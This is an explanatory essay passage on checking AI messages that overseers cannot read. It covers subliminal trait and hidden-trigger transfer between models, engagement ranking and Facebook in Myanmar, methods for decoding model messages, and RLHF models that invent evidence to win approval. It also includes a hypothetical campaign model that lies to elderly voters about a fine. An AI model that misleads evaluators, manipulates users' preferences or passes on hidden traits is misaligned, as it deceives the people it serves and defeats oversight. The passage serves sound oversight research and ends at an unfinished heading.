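*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In their basic experiment, they prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

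The student did not just read the numbers, as a listener reads a message. Training on them changed its weights. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait is a small change Δ to those weights. On a prompt *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J<sub>x</sub>*Δ, where *J<sub>x</sub>* records how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J<sub>x</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*J<sub>x</sub>*Δ, and

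$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\big(J_x^{\mathsf T}J_x\Delta\big)=\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is about numbers and the trait is about owls. This is not guaranteed if the student starts with different weights from the teacher.

In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, not from changed weights, so the calculation applies only by analogy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such a prompt acts like a constant push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this push.

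Independent researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) fine-tuned each student on 10,000 filtered lists and compared it with a student trained on lists from a teacher without the preference. The effect was large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. One Qwen student chose Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, while the comparison student did so in 0.06%. For a few animals, the student's preference decreased instead.

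A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. A more sophisticated test might do better, but a person reading the numbers would have little chance of telling the lists apart.

Evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one.

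Feng and colleagues also found that limiting how much the student could change often made the transfer stronger. With 25,800 lists, a student trained by full fine-tuning, which can adjust all the weights, named cats 3% of the time. A student trained with the most restrictive setting of LoRA, a method that limits the changes, did so 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues also produced it through full fine-tuning with enough data. In a related experiment, a stronger KL penalty also increased the transfer, up to a point.

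Models can pass on more than simple preferences. Gisler and colleagues report that Cloud's group also transferred broadly harmful behavior through numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred skills and a hidden trigger for a particular response, although some of these results needed more information from the teacher than its text.

Paraphrasing may not remove the trait if the teacher writes the paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues had a model with a preference for dolphins reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and used other models to check that the meaning stayed the same. Training on these paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points more than training on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. There was no clear effect for owls.

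Filters can also miss traces of meaning. In an earlier experiment with ordinary text, a preference for Catholicism spread between different kinds of model even after a filter had removed obvious references. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining examples. At the most restrictive LoRA setting, students trained on a newly generated and more strictly filtered set named Catholicism about half as often. A careful reader may therefore have been able to detect at least part of the apparently hidden influence.

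Subliminal learning matters to the campaign mainly if the campaign uses its speaker's messages to train another model. Suppose a translator deletes every threat and the campaign trains next year's speaker on the remaining text. If both speakers started from the same weights, the new one might still pick up some of the old one's habits.

### What the results say about people

The gibberish prompts and the number lists influenced machines, but neither was tested on people. There is no good reason to assume that a meaningless string that works on a language model would also persuade a voter. Subliminal learning is an especially poor comparison for a voter reading a text message, because it depends on training one model to imitate another that usually has the same starting weights.

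The closest human comparison uses pictures. Google DeepMind (2024) describes showing people two photographs of a vase, slightly altered so that an image-recognition model classified one as a cat and the other as a truck. Asked which looked more like a cat, people usually felt they were guessing. Still, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes can shift human perception, though they affect machines far more. A forced choice between two pictures is also very different from a decision to vote.

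People respond to the order in which they receive information and to features that a translation would lose, such as rhyme. In the rhyme experiments, the sayings already made sense, and rhyme made them seem more accurate. A campaign's speaker could plausibly learn to use rhyme or a catchy rhythm in the same way, but higher accuracy ratings for unfamiliar proverbs don't show that rhyme would raise turnout.

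The campaign could look for such an effect by testing the original against paraphrases. If turnout is 36% with the original and 34% with the paraphrases, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance takes about 9,000 people in each group. If the paraphrases lose the whole effect and turnout falls to 30%, about 1,000 per group is enough. Several paraphrases are better than one, because a single paraphrase could lower turnout just by being clumsily worded.

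A campaign without a translator could make rough paraphrases by machine-translating a message into English and back into Hmong. If these worked as well as the original in a large enough test, the original's exact wording probably had little effect. If they worked less well, the campaign wouldn't know whether the translation had removed a rhyme, an implied threat or the correct election date.

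## Engagement ranking in languages the company could barely read

For years, social media companies have rewarded messages for their effects without reading the messages, on a far larger scale than any campaign. For most of that time, their systems only ranked posts that people wrote. In this *engagement ranking*, software predicts how each user will react to posts and uses those predictions to decide which ones the user sees first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, such as retweeting a post, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

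A simple system of this kind adds its predictions up into one score:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid u,i)$$

Here *P*(*k* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that user *u* has reaction *k* to post *i*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight the company gives that reaction. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post about a school fair with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.15. A post insulting a minority with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34, so it appears first, even if every reply is an objection.

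The software can base its predictions on who wrote a post, who has already reacted to it and what the user did with earlier posts by the same author, so it doesn't need to understand either post.

A ranking system can only promote posts that people have written, whereas a model trained on clicks or reactions can invent a new falsehood for each listener. The posts also keep their ordinary meanings, because people write them for other people, so a company can understand them by hiring someone who reads the language.

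Ranking can also change what people write. They see which of their posts get replies and can write more like them, so the cycle of drafting, scoring and adjusting continues with people doing the drafting. An internal Facebook memo from December 2019, quoted in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), describes people posting "ever more outrageous things" to get comments and reactions, which led Facebook's software to spread the posts further.

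### What Twitter's ranking favored

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two Twitter feeds for each of 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system chose for each person. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Since everyone rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

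The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
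| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked feed made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the study. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their ranking systems and keep the ones that bring people back.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But users said they did not prefer the ranked feed's selection of political tweets, and a company that measured only time would have wrongly concluded that they did. Twitter could have discovered this without reading any tweets, by asking users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown.

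However, surveying the people who see a post doesn't protect the people it insults, who may not be in the audience. Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

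A modified version, which chose the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two tweets equally, greatly reduced attacks on the other side. This version needs someone or something to judge which tweets are hostile. In this study the participants judged them, and using GPT-4's ratings instead led to broadly similar conclusions about the ranked feed, but tweets in English are an easy case for both.

The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking, so a company with millions of posts to choose from might get different results. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

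It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on people's feelings about the other party over periods of up to three months. Neither that experiment nor the Twitter study, which looked at each feed at a single moment, could show what would happen if ranking changed how everyone writes. If years of ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would be in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds would understate ranking's total effect.

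### Changing what users like

A ranking system can get more engagement by finding posts that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. Suppose a user sees one news post a day and clicks on 30% of neutral posts and 25% of angry ones, but seeing an angry post today raises her chance of clicking on one tomorrow to 50%. A system that maximizes each day's clicks separately shows her neutral posts on both days and averages 0.60 clicks. A system that plans for both days shows her angry posts and averages 0.75. It can do this without a concept of anger, as long as it can predict that one group of posts makes later clicks more likely.

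*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines learning systems that change the data they will later receive. It separates three questions: whether changing users would improve the system's score, whether the training method would lead the system to learn this, and whether the system actually changes them. Training a system only on immediate results can keep it from acting on the incentive to change users.

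That protection is incomplete. If the angry post in the example got 35% of clicks on the first day, the short-sighted system would still choose it and change the user's tastes by accident. A company can also reintroduce the long-term incentive if it runs several short-sighted systems for a few weeks and keeps the one that retains the most users.

The 2020 paper tests its ideas in extremely simple environments, chosen so that any system able to learn the behavior would show it. These environments are useful for comparing training methods, but they provide little evidence of how often a real ranking system changes people's tastes.

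*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests a remedy on simulated users. A recommender trained only for engagement scored 6.40 when judged by the tastes users had after using it, but −1.24 when judged by the tastes they started with. With a penalty for shifting tastes, the scores were 5.48 and 5.61. Engagement fell by about a seventh, but the recommendations also suited users' original tastes.

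The penalty depends on estimates of what users like, not on what posts say, so a company could in principle use it in a language nobody on its staff reads. However, the researchers decided how the simulated users' tastes would change. A real company would have to estimate this from behavior and decide which changes are bad, since people sometimes acquire interests they're glad to have.

### How many people at Facebook could read Burmese

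Facebook in Myanmar is the closest real case of a principal with no one to read the text. Many people there used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. In August 2017, the country's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, killing thousands and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In August 2018, Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos on the site that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims. Nearly all were in Burmese, and some had been there for six years.

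Accounts of how many Burmese speakers reviewed posts for Facebook (now Meta) seem to conflict, partly because they refer to different dates. The earliest figures come from Facebook employees' private group messages, which Reuters obtained. Later figures come from the company. *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) gives one for June 2018, and *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) gives one for November.

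| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1, a contractor in Dublin | Reuters |
| Early 2015 | 2 | Reuters |
| 2015 | About 4, in Dublin and Manila | Reuters |
| 2017 | Never disclosed | Amnesty International |
| April 2018 | 5 | A book cited by Amnesty International |
| June 2018 | Over 60 | Su |
| November 2018 | 99 | Warofka |

The figure of five is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If it's right, Facebook hired at least 55 reviewers in about two months, although it told US senators in June 2018 that it had added dozens over the previous two years. Five may have been the size of one team, excluding contractors, or an old number close to the one for 2015. The figures for 2014 and 2015 are better supported, but the figure for 2017, which matters most, is missing.

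Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar in 2015, or about 1.8 million for each reviewer who could read Burmese. The other reviewers in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar read English. One told Reuters that when they found possible hate speech in a language they didn't understand, they would say "I don't know the language" and leave it to Facebook.

Reviewers mostly worked through posts that users had reported, and the reporting menu was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. After riots in Mandalay in July 2014, the government also began reporting posts to the company. A consultant who had helped arrange this told Reuters that the government had to translate the posts into English first.

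### What the software could read

Automated tools were little help. In 2018, Facebook offered users a button that translated Burmese posts into English. Reuters tried it on a post from August 2017 that called for killing every Muslim in Myanmar, using a slur for them. The translation was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech. But an English-speaking reviewer who relied on this translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

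Computers also stored Burmese text in two incompatible encodings, which are systems that assign a number to each character. Most of the world uses a standard called Unicode, but in 2018, according to Su, more than 90% of phones in Myanmar used another system, Zawgyi. A sentence written in one looked garbled on a phone set up for the other, and software that had learned to recognize a slur in Unicode could miss it in Zawgyi. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes how the company's engineers adjusted their hate speech detectors to handle Zawgyi and added software to convert between the two.

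Facebook said that in the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. It said this share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when it took action on about 64,000 pieces of content.

These percentages leave out everything Facebook missed. If a company finds 63 hateful posts itself, learns of 37 from users and never notices another 4,900, it can still report 63%. Amnesty points out the same gap in Facebook's worldwide figures. In 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had found about 94% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. An internal document from about a year earlier estimated that Facebook took action on about 2% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true, but estimating the second requires people who can read a sample of everything, including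 posts that neither users nor software have flagged.

### What ranking and payments added

Facebook left hateful posts up because it had too few reviewers, but the number of people who saw them depended partly on how it ranked posts.

In 2014, a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", worked with Facebook on stickers that users could add to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share." Matt Schissler, an academic in Myanmar who was in contact with the company, later said that Facebook's software had counted the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying the posts, and so had made hateful posts more popular. This is an activist's account, not a measurement, but the effect he describes would follow from the ranking formula, and the memo from December 2019 acknowledges that a comment expressing hatred of a post could count in the post's favor.

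Facebook also gave publishers a reason to seek engagement. Its Instant Articles program let them earn advertising money from stories that users read inside Facebook. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* says the program began accepting publishers from the Global South in 2016. Early on, Facebook did little to check the publishers' quality. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news organizations. The article says that number fell to two a year after the program's rollout and was zero in 2018, as fake news and clickbait sites replaced them.

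A successful clickbait site could earn ten times the average monthly salary. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked on digital rights in Myanmar, told Amnesty International that many of these sites spread stories against the Rohingya, such as claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. She also said that some owners ran their sites only for the money, including some who supported the civilian government. These owners also had an outcome-only reward, which they could earn without sharing the views they published.

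The fall from six sites to zero could reflect ranking, payments or both. The audience was also changing, since Facebook had gained more than ten million users in Myanmar by 2018. And the figures measure which sites were popular, not how much hatred they published.

The most specific evidence about recommendations comes from 2020, when Facebook staff investigated a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, whom the company had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the video's views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video after one ends. The staff concluded that "we are actively recommending divisive and inciting content".

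Chaining was common in Myanmar, which makes the 70% less striking. The same document gives two figures for chaining's share of all video time there, 53% and 40%. Shares of views and shares of time aren't directly comparable, but Wirathu's video may have benefited from chaining only somewhat more than an ordinary one. Even so, Facebook was spreading a video of a man it had banned, three years after the violence and after hiring many more Burmese speakers.

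### How much was due to ranking

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role. It called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", a judgment based partly on its own experience. The mission reported one post about a human rights defender four times. Commenters were calling for the person's death, but each time Facebook replied that the post didn't break its rules. Months later, the mission found at least 16 copies of the post.

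These findings concern what people posted and what Facebook failed to remove. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the ranking worked and didn't consider it. Amnesty did consider the ranking, and concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm. But most of the internal documents Amnesty relies on date from after 2017, and many describe Facebook in general. Amnesty was also supporting Rohingya demands for compensation from Meta.

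The spread of hatred also has other strong explanations. The army ran a propaganda campaign on Facebook for years. Hundreds of its personnel created fake accounts and pages about news or celebrities, then posted inflammatory comments when the most people would see them. By the end of 2017, the army chief's official page had 1.3 million followers, who could have seen his posts even in a chronological feed.

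The state had also discriminated against the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. Deadly violence broke out in 2012, when only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, concluded at the time that online rhetoric was unlikely to have been decisive.

Facebook stresses these wider causes in its own account. It paid a nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its role. According to Warofka's summary, the assessment concluded that Facebook hadn't done enough before 2018, was now taking the right steps, and couldn't fix the human rights situation in Myanmar alone. It also said the relationship between posts and violence was not fully understood. Critics have faulted the assessment for not examining the ranking. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from spreading hatred, the company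 declined to answer because of lawsuits over the same events.

Measuring how much ranking contributed would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use it. Amnesty cites a study that made this kind of comparison for radio in the Rwandan genocide. It found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a station broadcasting hatred than in those that couldn't. Facebook's ranking covered all of Myanmar at once, so no similar comparison is available. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) set out to measure how much social media algorithms spread hatred, but dropped the attempt after months because the companies share too little data.

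Ranking probably showed hateful posts to more people. The formula ranks posts higher when they provoke a response, the Twitter study found more hostility in a ranked feed, and Facebook's staff reached similar conclusions about their product. No one knows how much of the violence would have happened without the ranking.

### The people who could read

Facebook's staff could barely read Burmese, but people who could read it kept telling them what the posts said. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, who ran programs for a technology nonprofit in Myanmar, raised the problem with the company's head of global public policy. From 2014, activists reported dangerous posts to Facebook employees in a private group. Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015. Two months later, David Madden, the founder of a technology center in Yangon, told employees at the headquarters that Facebook could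 play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda.

These warnings often changed little. Reuters described a post that showed a photograph of an aid worker and called him a traitor to the nation. Users shared it 229 times. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that Facebook had rejected their report because it flagged the photograph and not the comment above it.

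During the 2014 riots, activists got no answer when they told the company that people were being killed. After the government blocked Facebook in Mandalay, Schissler asked a contact at the company about the block and heard back immediately. Facebook already watched its usage figures closely, and those figures show a block but not deaths in a riot.

In June 2017, two months before the army's campaign, Facebook staff told Rio that they reviewed reports in six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that most reports took more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. In April 2018, Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook's systems had caught a set of messages inciting violence between Buddhists and Muslims. Rio's organization and five others replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologized. Mia Garlick, a Facebook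 executive, later told Reuters that the company was "too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society".

The cost of reading can't have been the obstacle. Facebook's outsourced reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher figure, 100 reviewers would earn $1.2 million a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of Facebook's $15.9 billion profit in 2017. Even with the added cost of offices and managers, the company could have afforded its 99 reviewers years earlier, so it was closer to a principal who doesn't try to read than to one who can't.

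Hiring them helped but didn't solve the problem. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar identified 232 hateful posts on Facebook that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Few called openly for violence, partly because the group reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the study. Most used slurs or accused a whole people of being criminals, and such posts are harder to judge without knowing the country.

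Within a month, 132 of the posts had disappeared, although the group couldn't tell whether Facebook or the authors had deleted them. The group reported the other 100 through ordinary accounts in Myanmar. Facebook removed three at first and 13 more after appeals, and 84 stayed online. Half of the reports that got an answer took four days or longer, and by then most of the people who would ever see a post had probably seen it.

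## Ways to check messages one cannot read

Facebook could have solved much of its problem by hiring people who read Burmese. A principal that can't find enough readers can instead work out what messages mean from when the speaker sends them, measure more of their effects on listeners, or train the speaker in a way that keeps its language readable. Each option catches only some failures.

### Working out meanings from use

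In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate messages that nobody could read. They trained pairs of models to play cooperative games in which the models exchanged lists of numbers instead of words. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. The researchers had no bilingual speakers or translated texts to check translations against, so they counted two messages as meaning the same thing if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

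Let *x<sub>a</sub>* be what the speaker sees and *x<sub>b</sub>* what the listener sees. After a message *z*, Bayes' rule gives the listener's beliefs:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)$$

The main ingredient is *p*(*z* | *x<sub>a</sub>*), which is how often the speaker sends *z* in each situation. The mismatch between a model's message *z* and a human phrase *z′* is then

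$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\;\Big|\;z,z'\Big]$$

averaged over situations in which both are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

Suppose one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. Two of the shapes, including the hexagon, have many sides. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain of the shape, while one who hears "many" gives the hexagon a 50% chance, so the mismatch between their beliefs is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. "Few" rules out the hexagon, which makes the mismatch infinite, so "many" is the best translation of "hexagon".

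Now suppose the listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, but the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" would always make the listener pull the right lever, even though the description is false. Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead of actions because they wanted people to understand the models. They also prove that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of at most *D* lowers expected reward by at most √(2*D*). This limit is useful for close translations, but with a mismatch of 0.69 it guarantees nothing, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

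To learn how people use words in the driving game, the researchers recorded almost 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages. They then gave translations of the models' messages to a simulated human listener, which guessed which of two situations the speaker was in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for people's messages. The method worked better in a game about naming colors, where the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with people's own.

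This approach is good at detecting language drift. If a speaker writes "punk" whenever a picture shows a child, the method translates "punk" as "child". The Hmong campaign knows what was in each prompt, so it could use the method to check whether the speaker's words still have their ordinary meanings. It would also need records of people writing messages in the same situations.

But the method could miss a lie. Suppose the speaker mentions the invented fine only when the voter file shows an elderly person living alone. Its message then carries information about the voter, so the best translation would be something like "this person is old and lives alone". The campaign would learn that the speaker was targeting these voters, but not that it was telling them about a fine. The formula describes what a listener who knew the speaker's habits could infer, and voters don't know those habits.

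### Whether messages carry information and whether listeners use it

The campaign can learn something about its messages without translating them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signaling*, in which messages depend on what the speaker sees or plans to do, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the listener does. One measure of signaling is the mutual information between a message *m* and the speaker's next action *a*:

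$$\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

This is zero if the message says nothing about the action.

In one study, researchers trained two models on games in which each player's reward depended on both players' choices. The payoffs changed every round, and the players could send messages before choosing. The messages came to predict the senders' choices, with a score of 0.20 in the smallest game. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other player saw it. The score was still 0.20, even though the original messages could no longer affect the other player.

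The models appeared to communicate because each used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. When the researchers used separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.03.

Researchers tested whether a player was listening by changing the message, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether that player's choice probabilities changed. The change made almost no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The researchers warn against deleting messages to see whether performance falls, since a model may do badly just because an empty message is unfamiliar.

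To test for signaling, the campaign could train a classifier to guess from the Hmong text alone whether the recipient is elderly and lives alone. If the classifier succeeds, the speaker writes to these people differently. The reason might be harmless, such as a polite form of address for elders. To test for listening, the campaign could send some of these voters messages written for other people. If turnout falls sharply, something in the messages written for them has a strong effect, and a translator should read those messages first.

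Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when the message identifies a small group perfectly. If the speaker sends one message to the 2% of voters who are elderly and live alone and another to everyone else, the mutual information between message and group is only 0.14 bits. The campaign should therefore look at the classifier's results for each group separately. Neither test would catch a lie that the speaker tells everyone, because the signaling test depends on differences between messages and the listening test can't distinguish a lie from an effective reminder.

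### Readers who can't verify

A translator can recognize a threat or a plea at once, but she may still approve false claims if she lacks the facts or the time to check them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this worse. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, after finding that human evaluators also relied on simple tests.

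People then judged answers from before and after training. The 35 evaluators of the passage questions had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes each. Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
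| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

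In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the earlier paper's training code. The question-answering passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. In the programming task, the training code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

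Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in the general-preferences setting. They gave the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and had the new model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they took the full passage away but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't retrain models in the other two settings or repeat the test with people.

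The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead, although people did accept more wrong answers from the models trained in it. The coding mistake also makes the experiment more relevant to the Hmong campaign. In the experiment, the reward couldn't depend on the facts, and the speaker often didn't have them. The situation is similar when a campaign rewards turnout and gives the speaker too little information about a local dispute.

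The failed replication also suggests that the campaign should give both the speaker and the translator the relevant facts, such as the election notice and the candidates' voting records, and give the translator enough time to use them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage but only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes.

The campaign can also measure how well the translator does. Suppose it mixes 100 messages it knows to be false and 100 it knows to be true into the speaker's messages. She flags 80 of the false ones, 5 of the true ones and 9% of the speaker's. If *f* is the share of the speaker's messages that are false, then

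$$0.80f+0.05(1-f)=0.09$$

which gives an *f* of about 5%. This only works if the speaker's lies are as easy to recognize as the ones the campaign planted. After training against a reader's approval, they may be much harder. The campaign should therefore keep at least one reader whose judgments never affect the reward.

The same test works for a model used as a reader. It should measure both how often the model accepts bad messages and how often it rejects good ones, because a model that flags everything would catch every lie and still be useless. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes both kinds of mistake in its mathematical treatment of reviewers. Wei and colleagues' penalty from a model judge and the vetoes that Williams and colleagues tried also depend on the ability to tell good messages from bad.

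### A trial that measures more than turnout

The campaign can ask voters about the messages, since they can read the language and it can't. Voters don't normally report to the campaign without being asked. The campaign then needs a translator for a short questionnaire and the answers, instead of for 50,000 messages.

Suppose the district has 50,000 Hmong-speaking voters. The campaign randomly assigns 10,000 to receive nothing, 10,000 to receive one plain, translator-approved reminder, and 30,000 to receive the speaker's messages. It puts everyone in a household in the same group, because they may show each other their messages. The campaign needs the group that receives nothing because some voters will already believe false things about the election.

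A few days before the election, the campaign calls a random sample from each group and asks factual questions in Hmong, such as when the polls close, whether the county fines people who don't vote, and whether neighbors can find out if someone voted. It also asks what the campaign's messages told them. Factual questions are more useful than asking whether the campaign seemed honest, because honesty ratings had almost no relation to accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study.

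If 5% of people who received no messages believe in the fine and 10% of those who received the speaker's messages do, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance takes about 430 answers per group. If the speaker instead mentions the fine to only 2% of voters and convinces all of them, the overall share who believe in it rises from 5% to 6.9%. Detecting that increase takes about 2,400 answers per group.

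Calling more people from the groups most likely to be at risk costs much less. If elderly voters living alone make up 2% of the district, about 600 of them receive the speaker's messages and 200 receive nothing. Calling a few dozen from each group would be enough to find that nearly everyone who received the messages believes the fine is real. The turnout comparison is less sensitive. With 600 and 200 people, it can reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, so it would detect the threat that doubled turnout but might miss one that raised it by five points.

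The other measures cover different failures.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions before the election | Invented fines and wrong dates | False claims the questions don't cover |
| "What did the messages tell you?" | Unexpected claims and threats | Things people forget or are afraid to repeat |
| Results by age, household and earlier replies | Harm to a small group | Groups missing from the voter file |
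| Complaints and blocked numbers | Anger at pressure | People who don't know they were misled |
| The same questions after six weeks, and whether people regret taking the advice | Lasting false beliefs and lost trust | People who no longer answer |
| Turnout at the next election | Effects that fade or backfire | Why they did so |

The campaign should call the same share of people in every group, because a call about an election may itself encourage people to vote. It should also count how many people refuse to answer. If voters who felt threatened hang up, the remaining answers will make the speaker look better than it is.

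Asking the factual questions before the election gives the campaign time to send a correction. The campaign should decide in advance what result would make it stop, such as any group being much more likely to believe there is a fine than voters who received no message. Otherwise, it may be tempted to excuse such a result if turnout rises a lot.

Measuring effects later and more widely still doesn't show which message caused them, and it can't detect a false belief that nobody asks about. The answers also become less reliable as a check if the campaign trains on them. A speaker rewarded when listeners answer ten questions correctly may learn to teach those ten facts and lie about everything else. But delayed feedback can be useful in training too. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an answer before collecting feedback on it.

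### Copying a speaker before it drifts

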